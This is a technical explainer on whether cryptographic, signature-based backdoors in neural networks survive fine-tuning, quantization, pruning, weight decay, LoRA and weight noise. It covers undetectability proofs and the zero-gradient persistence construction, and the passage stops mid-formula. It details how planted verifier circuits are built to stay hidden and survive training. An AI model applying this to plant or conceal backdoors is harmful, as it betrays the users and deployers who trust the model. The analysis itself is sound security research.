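# Do Cryptographic Backdoors in Neural Networks Survive Fine-Tuning, Quantization and Weight Noise?

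## Cryptographic backdoors and what happens to a model after release

A backdoor in a neural network is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a specific change that the planter knows how to make. A cryptographic backdoor is built on the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures. To use it without the secret key, or in some designs even to detect it, an outsider would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no feasible computer can solve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, defined such backdoors precisely and proved that they exist under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their security proofs apply to the model as its maker delivered it. People who download a model usually change it by retraining it, shrinking it or running it on hardware that rounds every number,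 and the proofs do not establish whether the backdoor still works after those changes.

### Weights, training and triggers

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, and its output feeds the next layer. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. Nobody writes its weights by hand. The trainer starts from random values, runs the network on labelled examples and measures the error with a single number, the loss. Gradient descent then finds, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly (this rate is the gradient) and moves the weight a small step the other way:

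new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The trainer repeats this many thousands of times. A weight whose gradient is zero does not change, and one of the proofs about backdoors depends on this.

BadNets, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017, was the first backdoor attack that worked through training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes it in its guide to attacks on machine learning. The attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. A classifier trained normally on this data then put any image with the patch into that class. This kind of backdoor is a learned association like any other in the network, and no proof guarantees that it stays hidden.

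Goldwasser and colleagues consider a stronger adversary, the model's trainer. In their example, a bank hires an outside company, which they call Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank can check accuracy by trying the model on customers whose outcomes it withheld, but this does not test inputs that almost never occur. Snoogle could therefore build in a backdoor that approves any application with a certain tiny change, such as in the last digits of the requested amount, and then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people who want a loan.

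Goldwasser and colleagues formally define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first is a training procedure that returns a classifier and a backdoor key. The second takes the key and any input x, and returns an input x′ within a fixed small distance of x on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. For models that output a number between −1 and 1, the key holder can choose which end of that range the output lands on. The definition does not require the backdoor to be undetectable, which Goldwasser and colleagues treat as a further property.

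### Hash functions and signatures

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA3-256, one of the functions in NIST's *SHA-3 Standard* (2015), always produces 256 bits. There are far more possible messages than digests, so some messages must share a digest. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly find two such messages, or work back from a digest to a message that produces it. A hash function doesn't have to be a conventional computer program. In *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026) compiled small versions of the SHA-3 design into layers of neuron-like gates.

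According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a digital signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key. Signing takes the signing key and a message and produces a string of bits, the signature. Verification takes the verification key, the message and the signature, and outputs accept or reject. In practice, signers usually sign a hash of the message rather than the whole message, so verification includes computing that hash.

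The guarantee holds even against a forger who has the verification key and can request genuine signatures on as many messages of her choice as she has time for. Her chance of producing a valid message–signature pair that she was not given must be negligible, meaning that as the keys get longer it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in their length. Schemes with this property exist if one-way functions do, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* points out that all of cryptography relies on that assumption, so the backdoor needs no unusual assumption of its own.

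### The signature backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a backdoor that uses no cryptography. It divides the input's coordinates into n groups and checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even. The backdoor activates if the resulting n bits match a secret n-bit string. For any given input, a randomly chosen secret matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is negligible for n in the hundreds. Someone who knows the secret can make any input match by flipping at most one sign per group. But anyone who reads the network or collects enough triggered inputs can find the secret string and use the backdoor too.

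A signature removes this weakness. Write the input as three parts: w, the bulk of it; y, a single bit; and σ, a stretch of n bits long enough to hold a signature. Call the original model h. The backdoored model computes as follows:

- if σ is a valid signature on (w, y) under the verification key, output (−1)ʸ, which is +1 when y is 0 and −1 when y is 1;
- otherwise, output h(w, y, σ), exactly as the original model would.

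The model contains the verification key, and the attacker keeps the signing key. To trigger the backdoor on a given w, the attacker sets y to the answer she wants, signs the pair (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 coordinates. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, has 512-bit signatures. A signature of that length would be hard to hide in a loan form, but in a 224 by 224 colour image the trigger changes at most 513 of the 150,528 values, each only in its last bit. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same design and allows the message to be a specific feature of the input.

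The construction works on any classifier h, regardless of how it was trained, because it adds a separate check without changing h. It has two security properties, both of which follow from the difficulty of forging signatures.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that only queries the model can distinguish it from a clean one. Formally, for any polynomial-time algorithm that submits inputs of its choice, reads the outputs and then answers "backdoored" or "clean", the probability of answering "backdoored" may differ only negligibly between the two models. The signature backdoor meets this definition because the two models agree on every input that lacks a valid signature. To find an input on which they disagree, a tester would have to produce a valid signature without the signing key, which the scheme rules out. The tester therefore gets the same answers from both models.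 This applies to the bank's accuracy tests and to tests for robustness to small changes in the input. Even if Snoogle starts from a classifier whose answers no small perturbation can change, every input to the backdoored copy has a near neighbour that produces the attacker's chosen answer, and no efficient search by an outsider will find that neighbour.

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs, even many of them made from starting points the observer chose, gives her no real help in making a new one. She is compared with an observer who has the model but no examples, because ordinary classifiers have weak spots that anyone may find. Suppose she produces a new input that fools the model. If it works through the verifier, it contains a signature the attacker never issued, which is a forgery. If it works some other way, she did not need the attacker's examples. She could have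 generated her own key pair, put her verification key into a copy of the model, made as many triggered inputs as she wished, and found the same weak spot in h. In the bank example, a customer who buys one cleaned profile can submit it again, but he cannot use it to clean his neighbour's profile, because the signature covers everything else on the form.

### What reading the weights reveals

Someone who inspects the model's internals can still find the verifier. Michael Kim, one of the paper's four authors, told Quanta Magazine that the crudest version might be code amounting to "If the evil mechanism is triggered, then do something different". A version built entirely from neurons is less obvious, but a block of units that checks a signature does not look like the product of ordinary training, and the construction does not disguise it. An inspector who recognises the block knows that the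 model has a backdoor and can remove it, but she cannot use it. She has the verification key, but in a secure signature scheme that key does not help anyone forge a signature. Even with all the weights, she cannot find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

White-box undetectability is a stronger property, which means that no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even given all the weights and the full wiring of the network. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for some simple networks with a single hidden layer by hiding a secret direction in the random initial weights. However, the trigger in their main construction is the key added to the input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key. They left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. *Injecting Undetectable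 Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines the two properties by placing a signature check inside a network that has gone through cryptographic obfuscation, which makes a program unintelligible while preserving what it computes.

### What users do to a released model

Many developers now publish open-weight models, which the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* defines as models whose trained weights anyone can download and run locally. After publication, the developer can't control what users do with the model. A buyer like the bank has much the same freedom once Snoogle has delivered the file.

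The most common change is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on new data. In full fine-tuning, any weight can change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared checkpoints before and after training and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15 per cent of weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, changed far fewer weights, leaving 86 per cent unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Since that model has 671 billion weights, about 94 billion still changed.

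Fine-tuning can change nearly every weight in a layer while moving the weights very little overall. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of merging fine-tuned versions of one decision model, found that after one fine-tune only 2 to 7 per cent of the weights in the sampled layers and the output head were bit-for-bit identical to the released ones. In the embeddings, the table that assigns a vector to each word or word fragment, the share was 81 per cent, presumably because most entries never came up in the new data. The change across the whole model had a length (the square root of the sum of squared differences) of 6.34, less than half of one per cent of the weights' own length of 1,427.

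Low-rank adapters (LoRA) let a trainer fine-tune a model with fewer resources. The trainer freezes the existing weights and adds small trainable matrices, as *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object* (2026) explains. In the standard form, these come in pairs, B and A, whose product has the same shape as a frozen weight matrix W, and the layer computes with W + BA. Users often add BA to W permanently after training, which changes almost every entry of W even though the trainer adjusted comparatively few numbers.

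Pruning saves memory and time by setting some weights to zero, typically those already closest to zero, or by removing whole units. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a small set of values. A model stored at 4 bits per weight has 16 such values, commonly with a separate scale for each small block of weights, so nearly every weight changes. Low-precision inference uses arithmetic that keeps few digits, so multiplications and sums pick up small rounding errors even when the stored weights are unchanged.

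Most people make these changes for convenience, without thinking about backdoors. Others make them to remove a backdoor, and NIST lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning among the ways to repair a model after one is found. Goldwasser and colleagues considered one such change and proved that a trainer can build a network that plain gradient descent leaves unchanged. The proof does not cover pruning or rounding, because they do not use the gradient.

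Changes to a model's weights after release look fatal to a backdoor that checks a signature. Routine fine-tuning or rounding to 4 bits changes almost every weight used in the check, and a single wrong bit at the end of that long computation makes the check fail. A BadNets patch usually still works with a few pixels wrong, because the network responds to patterns that resemble the patch, but a signature with one wrong bit is almost never valid. Errors inside the computation are also damaging. Flipping one bit of a message flips about half the bits of its digest, and an error early in the hash computation spreads in the same way, so the final comparison fails and the verifier rejects a valid signature. The model would then behave normally on every input, including the attacker's, and only the attacker would know that the backdoor had broken.

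## What it means for a backdoor to persist

A signature backdoor that fine-tuning has broken no longer works, but it may be as hard to detect as it was before. Researchers use the word "persistence" for at least five claims about a model, and a model can satisfy some of them while failing others:

- Gradient descent does not move the weights.
- A particular triggered input still produces the attacker's output after someone edits the model.
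- The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, stays above a certain level.
- No efficient test can tell the edited model from a clean one.
- Outsiders still cannot make working triggers.

Goldwasser and colleagues use "persistent" only for a property related to gradient descent. A network is persistent for a given loss if the gradient of that loss is zero at the current weights. "Zero-gradient persistence" is a clearer name, because the property concerns the weights and one training method, not the trigger.

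Experimenters mostly report the attack success rate. A high rate does not guarantee that a particular trigger works or that the backdoor still requires the key. For example, a damaged verifier might accept valid signatures on nine loan applications out of ten but reject the one from the attacker's paying customer. As for the key, a simple verification circuit might hash part of the input and compare all 256 bits of the digest with a stored value. If an edit leaves 236 of those comparisons stuck at "match", the attacker's trigger works as well as before, and clean accuracy hardly changes because an ordinary input passes the remaining 20 comparisons only about once in a million times. But an outsider without the key can now find a passing input in about a million tries.

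Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, present a backdoor that makes a network give nearly the same output for two quite different inputs. They measure the advantage the key gives by "backdoor strength", which is the smallest gap between outputs that any efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap that the key holder ever gets. A strength above 1 means that the key holder always gets a smaller gap than any efficient outsider can. They point out that one of the white-box undetectable backdoors from 2022, the one for networks of random cosine features, has a strength below 1, so although its trigger works, an outsider can do better without the key.

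### A general definition

A usable definition has to name the edits, the damage they may do and how often the trigger must work. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, define a successful backdoor with two probabilities. A triggered input must land in the attacker's target class with probability close to 1, and the error rate on clean inputs may rise by at most a small constant. Both conditions carry over to edited models. Write w for the weights of the backdoored model and E(w) for the weights after an edit E. The backdoor persists against a family of edits, at accuracy cost δ and with probability p, if every edit E in the family that lowers clean accuracy by at most δ satisfies

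Pr[ the model with weights E(w) gives the attacker's output on a triggered input ] ≥ p

The probability runs over the choice of input, the attacker's keys, any random choices in the edit and any noise while the model runs. With no edit and p = 1, this is essentially the original requirement of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose backdoor must work on every input in a stated set.

Persistence has to be defined relative to a family of edits, because no backdoor survives every edit. Someone who has found the verifier can disconnect its output without losing accuracy, and anyone can discard the weights and train a new model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two limits. For pruning, random noise and clipping (forcing large weights back into a narrower range), it allows at most a 5 per cent loss of clean accuracy, since a defence that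 ruins the model is useless. That cap would not limit fine-tuning, which can preserve accuracy indefinitely and amounts to retraining after enough passes over the data, so the paper limits fine-tuning to five passes.

A family can also contain sequences of edits. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned backdoored language models on clean data for the original task (judging the sentiment of film reviews), and then on programming and mathematics problems. The attacker did not control these rounds and could not predict them.

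The probability p means little by itself, because a trigger often fools clean models too. A better measure of persistence is the difference between p and the trigger's success rate on a clean model that has gone through the same edit. Eggen and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier, ResNet18, that made it classify 90 per cent of triggered pictures of one type of blood cell (erythroblasts) as another (basophils). After they added noise to the weights, the rate was 55 per cent, plus or minus 11 points. This is weak evidence that the backdoor survived, because the same triggered pictures had already fooled the clean model 49 per cent of the time. The evidence was much stronger for a different architecture and pair of cell types, where the rate was 93 per cent after noise and zero for the clean model.

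Bogdanov and colleagues proved a theorem that specifies every part of the definition. Their trainer picks a secret vector z, with an entry of +1 or −1 for each of the n input coordinates, and draws a random first layer that maps z almost to zero. Adding z to any input therefore hardly changes the layer's m outputs. The family consists of every efficient training procedure that leaves this first layer frozen and keeps the later layers well-conditioned, so that the most a layer stretches any vector is at most γ times the least. The trigger works with probability 1 for every procedure in the family. The key holder's advantage over outsiders starts at roughly 2^(n/m), and each later layer can reduce it by a factor of γ and by a constant factor that depends on the activation function. The theorem also covers undetectability and outsiders' inability to make triggers. It gives no guarantee if the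 user fine-tunes the first layer as well, because the family excludes that procedure.

### Kinds of edit

Edits differ in what determines the error they cause and in how large it can get.

| Edit | What determines the error | Size of the error | Static or transient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The gradient of the loss on the user's data | No fixed limit; depends on the step size and number of steps | Static |
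| Quantization | The distance from each weight to the nearest allowed value | At most half the gap between neighbouring values, for weights within their range | Static |
| Weight noise | Chance | Typically about σ, the standard deviation, but sometimes several times that | Either |
| Pruning | The rule for choosing what to remove | The whole weight, or the whole output of a unit | Static |
| Low-precision arithmetic | The rounding of each product and sum | Depends on the number format and the length of the sum | Transient |

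Static errors enter the weights once and stay there. Transient errors occur each time the model runs, as when analogue hardware adds new noise to every multiplication. Low-precision arithmetic is a borderline case because its errors vary with the input, but the same input on the same hardware usually produces the same errors.

Quantization recipes are mostly public and deterministic, so an attacker can round the model herself before release and check that the trigger still works. She can estimate how often random noise will break the trigger, but she can't predict whether it will break in a particular copy. Fine-tuning is harder to test in advance because the error it introduces depends on data she may never see.

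Transient errors also let the attacker retry. If a trigger works with probability 0.1 each time the noise is redrawn, then submitting the same input 20 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. Resubmitting an input doesn't help when the errors are static, because an input that fails once will fail every time.

### Undetectable models stay undetectable

A backdoor's undetectability survives editing far more easily than its trigger does. Suppose a clean model C and a backdoored model B are random outputs of their respective training procedures, and no efficient test can tell them apart, even with access to all the weights. If F is any efficient edit that uses no secret knowledge, such as fine-tuning on a given dataset, then no efficient test can tell F(C) from F(B) either.

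To prove it, suppose some test T answers "backdoored" on F(B) more often than on F(C), by a margin a. Build a new test for unedited models that takes a model, applies F to it and runs T on the result. This new test is efficient because F and T are, and its margin is

Pr[ T(F(B)) = "backdoored" ] − Pr[ T(F(C)) = "backdoored" ] = a

By assumption, no efficient test on the unedited models has more than a negligible margin. So a is negligible too.

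F can be a series of edits, since a short sequence of efficient steps is itself efficient. Bogdanov and colleagues use a statistical version of the argument, the data processing inequality, which doesn't require the edit or the test to be efficient. They show that their backdoored first layer is statistically close to an honest one, and conclude that the whole network trained on top of it is equally close. In both their construction and that of Choudhary and colleagues, the margin shrinks as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Editing cannot enlarge the margin in either construction.

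Choudhary and colleagues compare their backdoored model with a clean model plus a calibrated amount of Gaussian noise. The result preserves only this comparison, so after fine-tuning, their guarantee is relative to a fine-tuned copy of the noisy model, which may differ from a fine-tuned copy of the clean model without noise.

The proof also needs white-box undetectability. If the backdoor is only black-box undetectable, the new test can query the model but cannot fine-tune it, because it does not have the weights. Fine-tuning could in principle damage a signature verifier so that it accepts many ordinary inputs. A few queries would then expose a backdoor that no queries could have found before fine-tuning.

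None of this settles whether the trigger still works after an edit. The proof applies equally to leaving the weights unchanged, which preserves the trigger, and to setting them all to zero, which destroys it, because both are efficient edits. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors could be made to survive gradient descent.

A defender without the key therefore cannot confirm that she has removed a backdoor by testing the model. If she fine-tunes a suspect model and then tests it for a working backdoor, the test must raise an alarm with almost the same probability on clean models given the same fine-tuning as on models whose backdoor survived. A test that catches nine surviving backdoors in ten gives a false alarm on about nine clean models in ten. She may still have good reason to believe the backdoor is gone, but only from what she knows about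 the edit, for example that she retrained the model from scratch.

A signature backdoor is easier to check once a defender has located the circuit that verifies signatures. She could write her own verification key into the edited circuit, sign an input with the matching signing key and see whether the circuit accepts it. Acceptance would suggest that the attacker's backdoor still works but wouldn't prove it, because the edit may have damaged the weights that held the attacker's key before she replaced it.

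### Three difficult cases

Goldwasser and colleagues designed networks that plain gradient descent leaves unchanged. If that is the only edit, a backdoor in such a network persists perfectly under the general definition, but the user will soon notice that the loss never falls. Training for a few steps and checking whether any weight changed is an efficient test, so an untrainable network is not white-box undetectable if the clean models it imitates are trainable. Zero-gradient persistence is not evidence of a backdoor, since a trainer can also make any clean network unresponsive to gradient descent.

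Measures based on how much of the original success remains work poorly for a backdoor that activates only after fine-tuning. In *Hibernated Backdoor* (2022), a classifier of handwritten digits had an attack success rate of 0.16 per cent when delivered and 98.22 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on clean images. The general definition still applies because it concerns only the edited model. Here p is about 0.98 for that fine-tuning and close to zero for no edit. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes similar dormant behaviour in language models.

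Such cases also show why the family has to specify the data. *All-in-One* (2026), whose attack was not designed to survive fine-tuning, fully fine-tuned a compromised language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on two datasets. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the backdoor's success rate reached 93 per cent within 100 steps and 95 per cent by step 400. On CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, the rate was 5 per cent after 100 steps and zero by step 400.

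The attacker may also need to compute a new trigger after the edit. Choudhary and colleagues find triggers by optimising against the feature encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features. If a user fine-tunes the encoder, the old trigger may stop working even though the planted weights further on are intact. An attacker who obtains the edited weights can run the optimisation again, but one who never sees them has only the old trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues allow the trigger-making algorithm to read the model as delivered. A claim of persistence should also state whether the algorithm may read the edited model. If it may, the attacker's results should be compared with those of an outsider who has the same access, because anyone with the weights can search for inputs that fool the model.

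A signature does not depend on the model's weights, so re-signing the same message does not help if the verifier is broken. But different messages send different values through the circuit, so some valid signatures may still pass despite static damage. If the damaged verifier accepts one valid signature in a thousand, an attacker with the edited weights can sign thousands of slightly different loan applications and test them privately until one passes. Without those weights, she has to test them by submitting them to the bank.

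## The proof that gradient descent can leave a network unchanged

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a persistence result for only one kind of edit, gradient descent. They give an informal argument about the signature verifier, then a theorem about whole networks. Both require certain values to be exactly zero, and common training methods turn many of those zeros into small nonzero numbers.

### Why the verifier receives no gradient

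Someone who fine-tunes a backdoored model runs it on her own data and computes gradients from the outputs. She cannot forge a signature, so the verification circuit answers "no" on every input she can make. Suppose the circuit ends in a ReLU, a unit that outputs its weighted sum s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. A "no" means that s is negative, so the output r is 0 and stays at 0 if s changes slightly. For any weight w inside the circuit, the chain rule gives

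∂loss/∂w = ∂loss/∂r × ∂r/∂s × ∂s/∂w

The middle factor is zero whenever s is negative, so the product is zero. A threshold gate at the end has the same effect. The weight that connects r to the rest of the network doesn't change either, because its gradient is proportional to r. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive gradient descent without any special design.

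The argument assumes that the fine-tuning data contain no triggered inputs. The fine-tuner cannot make such inputs, but she may have collected some. A bank that retrains its loan model every year on past applications would include the ones from Snoogle's customers. Suppose those customers defaulted and the bank now labels their applications "refuse". The verifier outputs "yes" on them, so the ReLU is active, and gradients flow into the circuit and weaken it. If the circuit ends in a threshold gate, whose slope is zero on both sides of the threshold, the weights inside the circuit still receive no gradient, but the connection from the circuit to the output can weaken.

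### The definition and the theorem

Definition 5.6 of Goldwasser and colleagues puts zero-gradient persistence into symbols. For a loss ℓ, a network with weights w is ℓ-persistent to gradient descent if

∇ℓ(w) = 0

where ∇ℓ is the list of the loss's partial derivatives, one for each weight. A footnote mentions a looser version in which the gradient is merely small. The exact version has an advantage over it. If the gradient is exactly zero, the first step leaves the weights where they are, so the second step starts from the same place and leaves them there too, and so on indefinitely. If the gradient is only small, the weights move, and the gradient may be larger at their new position.

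Theorem 5.7 states that for any network N of depth d, there is a network N′ that gives the same output as N on every input and is ℓ-persistent for every loss ℓ. N′ has depth d + 1, its size is at most a constant multiple of N's, and building it takes time proportional to the size of N.

The construction places three copies of N side by side, all reading the same input, and adds one output unit that takes a majority vote. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the outputs of the copies, each 0 or 1, then N′ outputs 1 when

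v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2

and 0 otherwise. The copies are identical, so they always agree, the sum is always 0 or 3, and N′ gives the same answer as N.

To prove that every partial derivative is zero, change one weight and leave the others alone. There are two cases:

- The weight is inside one of the copies. The change can flip that copy's vote at most, and the other two copies still form a majority. The output of N′ stays the same however large the change is.
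- The weight is in the output unit. The three votes agree, so the threshold can move from 3/2 to anywhere between 0 and 3 without affecting the result. If one of the three coefficients changes from 1 to c, a unanimous "yes" adds up to 2 + c, which still exceeds 3/2 as long as c is above −1/2.

The output therefore stays constant as any one weight varies over some range, so its derivative with respect to that weight is zero. By the chain rule, the derivative of any loss computed from the output is also zero.

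Goldwasser and colleagues add that the result is numerically robust. Any single weight can move by up to 3/2 in either direction without changing the output on any input. Estimating the gradient by nudging each weight in turn and measuring the loss will therefore also give zero.

### What the three copies add

The proof requires each copy to output exactly 0 or 1. It does not cover a network that outputs a probability, because the majority gate would turn the probability into 0 or 1, and N′ would no longer compute the same function as N.

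Networks built entirely from threshold gates have a zero gradient almost everywhere, even without copying. A threshold gate's output jumps at the threshold and is flat on either side. Unless some weighted sum lies exactly on its threshold, small enough changes to the weights leave every gate's output unchanged. Plain gradient descent therefore cannot train such networks.

The copies matter when a sum lies exactly on its threshold, which is common in hand-built circuits with whole-number weights. In the hash circuits of Domunco and colleagues, one gate computes "b and not a" for two bits by testing whether b − a ≥ 1. When b is 1 and a is 0, the sum equals the threshold, and any reduction in the weight on b turns the gate off. In a single network, the output can jump at this point, so the derivative may not exist. In N′, the other two copies outvote the failed one, and the partial derivative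 is zero.

This protection fails if the same weight changes in two copies. If lowering the weight on b flips one copy's vote, lowering it in two copies flips the final output. When the sum is exactly at the threshold, an arbitrarily small reduction is enough. Partial derivatives cannot show this because each one measures the effect of changing a single weight. Majority voting is a general way to correct errors, and it is always vulnerable to identical errors.

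Identical errors are also the most likely kind here. The three copies have the same weights, read the same inputs and count equally in the vote, so a training rule that treats all weights alike will change all three in the same way. These changes are zero under plain gradient descent, but most real training includes something more.

### Weight decay

Theorem 5.7 speaks of every loss, but the chain-rule step works only for losses that depend on the weights through the network's outputs. Weight decay, a standard part of training, breaks this condition. It pulls every weight towards zero to discourage needlessly large ones, and its basic form is a penalty added to the loss:

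total loss = loss from outputs + (λ/2) × sum of squared weights

The penalty's gradient for a weight w is λw, which is zero only if w is zero. Under Definition 5.6, N′ is therefore not persistent for this total loss. With step size η, and with a zero gradient from the outputs, each step gives

new weight = old weight − η × λ × old weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight

With a learning rate η of 0.0001 and a weight decay λ of 0.1, each step shrinks the weight by one part in 100,000, so the weight halves after ln 2 ÷ 0.00001 steps, or about 69,000. Each vote in the majority gate then counts for 1/2 instead of 1, and three votes add up to 3/2. If the threshold is still 3/2, the sum falls below it after one more step, and N′ outputs 0 on every input from then on.

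The training recipe determines whether the threshold shrinks. Networks store thresholds as biases, constants added to the weighted sum, and many recipes exempt biases from decay. If weights and thresholds shrink at the same rate, each gate's weighted sum shrinks in proportion to its threshold, so its output stays the same. A network made only of threshold gates can therefore keep working under that kind of decay for a very long time.

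Gates inside the copies can fail much sooner than the majority gate. An AND gate, which should output 1 only if all k of its inputs are 1, fails once its weights drop from 1 to below 1 − 1/(2k), if its threshold stays at k − 1/2. For two inputs this takes about 29,000 steps at the same settings. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that any signature scheme can be converted into one whose verifier consists of many small checks followed by one large AND. An AND over 256 checks would fail after about 200 steps. The gate that tests b − a ≥ 1 has no margin for error and would fail after the first step, unless the trainer stores the weights in a low-precision format. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, the nearest number below 1 is about 0.996, so ordinary rounding cancels each tiny reduction and the weight stays at 1.

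The damage also depends on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Many trainers use AdamW, a variant that applies decay separately from this division, and the figures above hold for it. If the trainer instead adds the penalty to the gradient, it is the only gradient these weights have, so the division cancels λ. Each weight then moves by about η per step and falls from 1 to 1/2 in about 5,000 steps.

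A typical fine-tuning run is shorter than 69,000 steps. At the settings above, 1,000 steps shrink each weight by 1 per cent, which leaves the majority gate intact but breaks the 256-input AND. When decay shrinks ordinary useful weights, the loss rises and the gradient pushes them back. A verifier that never affects the loss has zero gradient, so gradient updates don't alter it, but they don't repair the damage from decay either.

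### Smooth activations and substitute gradients

Most current language models use smooth activation functions, whose slope is zero only at isolated points. Domunco and colleagues compile their threshold gates into SwiGLU layers, which use the SiLU (or Swish) function, s/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For large negative s, its slope is close to zero but not equal to it, at about −0.0004 for s = −10 and −0.00000004 for s = −20. A verifier that ends in such a unit therefore receives a small gradient on every ordinary input.

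Plain gradient descent would take a very long time to move a weight with gradients that small. Adam can move it much faster because it divides by the typical size of the gradient, so tiny gradients with a consistent sign still produce steps of roughly normal length. This stops only when the gradients are small compared with a constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to the divisor. A gradient of exactly zero stays zero after the division, so the vanishing-gradient argument holds for a ReLU under Adam but can fail for a smooth activation, even one that is almost flat. Domunco and colleagues left open whether gradient descent can learn circuits like theirs, and their construction does not guarantee that gradient descent would preserve one already in place.

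Surrogate gradients cause a similar problem for true threshold gates. The real slope of such a gate is zero, so people who train networks containing these gates compute the output with the hard threshold but compute gradients as if the gate had a gentle slope. Theorem 5.7 concerns the true gradient and gives no protection against this method. The majority vote doesn't protect N′ either, because the three copies receive identical surrogate gradients and change in the same way. Evolution strategies, which try random changes to all the weights at once and move towards the ones that help, can also flip two copies in the same trial.

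### Freezing only the hidden part

Users would notice if fine-tuning changed none of the network's weights, so an attacker would rather deliver a classifier that trains normally alongside a verifier that does not change. The verifier's gradient must then stay zero at every set of weights that fine-tuning passes through, because the classifier's weights keep changing. In N′, a zero gradient at delivery is enough, since no weights change afterward.

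The connections between the two parts can break this condition. In a standard fully connected layer, every unit has a weight for every unit in the layer below. To keep the verifier and the classifier independent, the attacker sets the weights between them to zero, but fine-tuning can change a zero weight like any other. The gradient of the weight from verifier unit k to classifier unit j is

(response of the loss to j's weighted sum) × (output of k)

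Units in the middle of a hash computation output 1 on roughly half of all ordinary inputs, so this product is usually not zero. After one step, the classifier depends slightly on the verifier's intermediate results. At the next step, the loss depends on those results too, and gradients start to flow into the verifier if the units that produce them are ReLUs or smooth units. Threshold gates throughout the verifier would block these gradients, as would an architecture with no connections between the classifier and the verifier.

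The verifier also needs a unit that combines its answer with the classifier's. On ordinary inputs this unit passes on the classifier's output, so it receives gradients and changes. Suppose a valid signature adds 10 to a score that rarely goes below −5. If fine-tuning makes the classifier more confident and its scores reach −20, a valid signature no longer decides the answer, even though none of the verifier's weights have changed.

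A verifier circuit in a language model would usually read its input through trainable layers such as the embeddings, so fine-tuning can change what reaches the circuit without changing the circuit. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes this difficulty in a different attack, which plants units in a pretrained transformer to capture the data that a user later fine-tunes it on. These units share modules that prepare their inputs, and whenever one unit fires, the weights in the shared modules change too. These updates were large but rare, and averaging over a batch usually made them tolerable. However, several in one step could damage the model beyond recovery, so the attackers had to tune each module's parameters carefully, sometimes over several fine-tuning runs.

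Low-rank adapters preserve some parts of the circuit and disturb others. An adapter changes a layer's weights from W to W + BA, where B starts at zero and A at random values. The trainer freezes W, so weight decay cannot shrink it. Each row of W holds the incoming weights of one unit. If the loss does not respond to a verifier unit, the matching row of B has a zero gradient and stays at zero, so the adapter leaves that unit's incoming weights unchanged.

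The joining unit is different because an adapter can change its weight on the verifier. In full fine-tuning without decay, this weight has a zero gradient and doesn't change, because the verifier outputs 0 on ordinary inputs. With an adapter, the change in the weight is the joining unit's row of B multiplied by the verifier's column of A. Training changes that row of B, and the column of A still holds its random starting values, so the product is generally not zero. The change has no effect while the verifier outputs 0, so the training data give no signal to correct it. It takes effect only when someone submits a valid signature.

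Two later proofs avoid these problems by assuming that the hidden part stays fixed. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* includes a lemma that its watermark, a signature check that proves who owns a model, persists under "any classifier modifications". The proof assumes the verifier stays unchanged, which is reasonable for that design because the verifier is a separate block connected in parallel with the network. The proof does not cover a verifier made of trainable weights in the same file. Bogdanov and colleagues hide their backdoor in a frozen first layer and point to random feature learning, an existing practice in which trainers keep a random first layer fixed and train only the later layers.

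### Persistence theorems since 2022

No later theorem shows that a verification circuit made of ordinary trainable weights survives ordinary fine-tuning. Choudhary and colleagues prove that their backdoor is undetectable, but they rely on experiments to judge how well it survives fine-tuning. Most theorems about survival come from research on watermarks, where a model's owner hides a mark in the model and a thief tries to remove it.

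Some of these results limit how far the weights can move. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes a watermark for models that control robots. It considers gradient descent in which no gradient is longer than G and the step sizes add up to at most S. The total movement is the sum of the individual steps, so the final weights lie within a distance

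G × S

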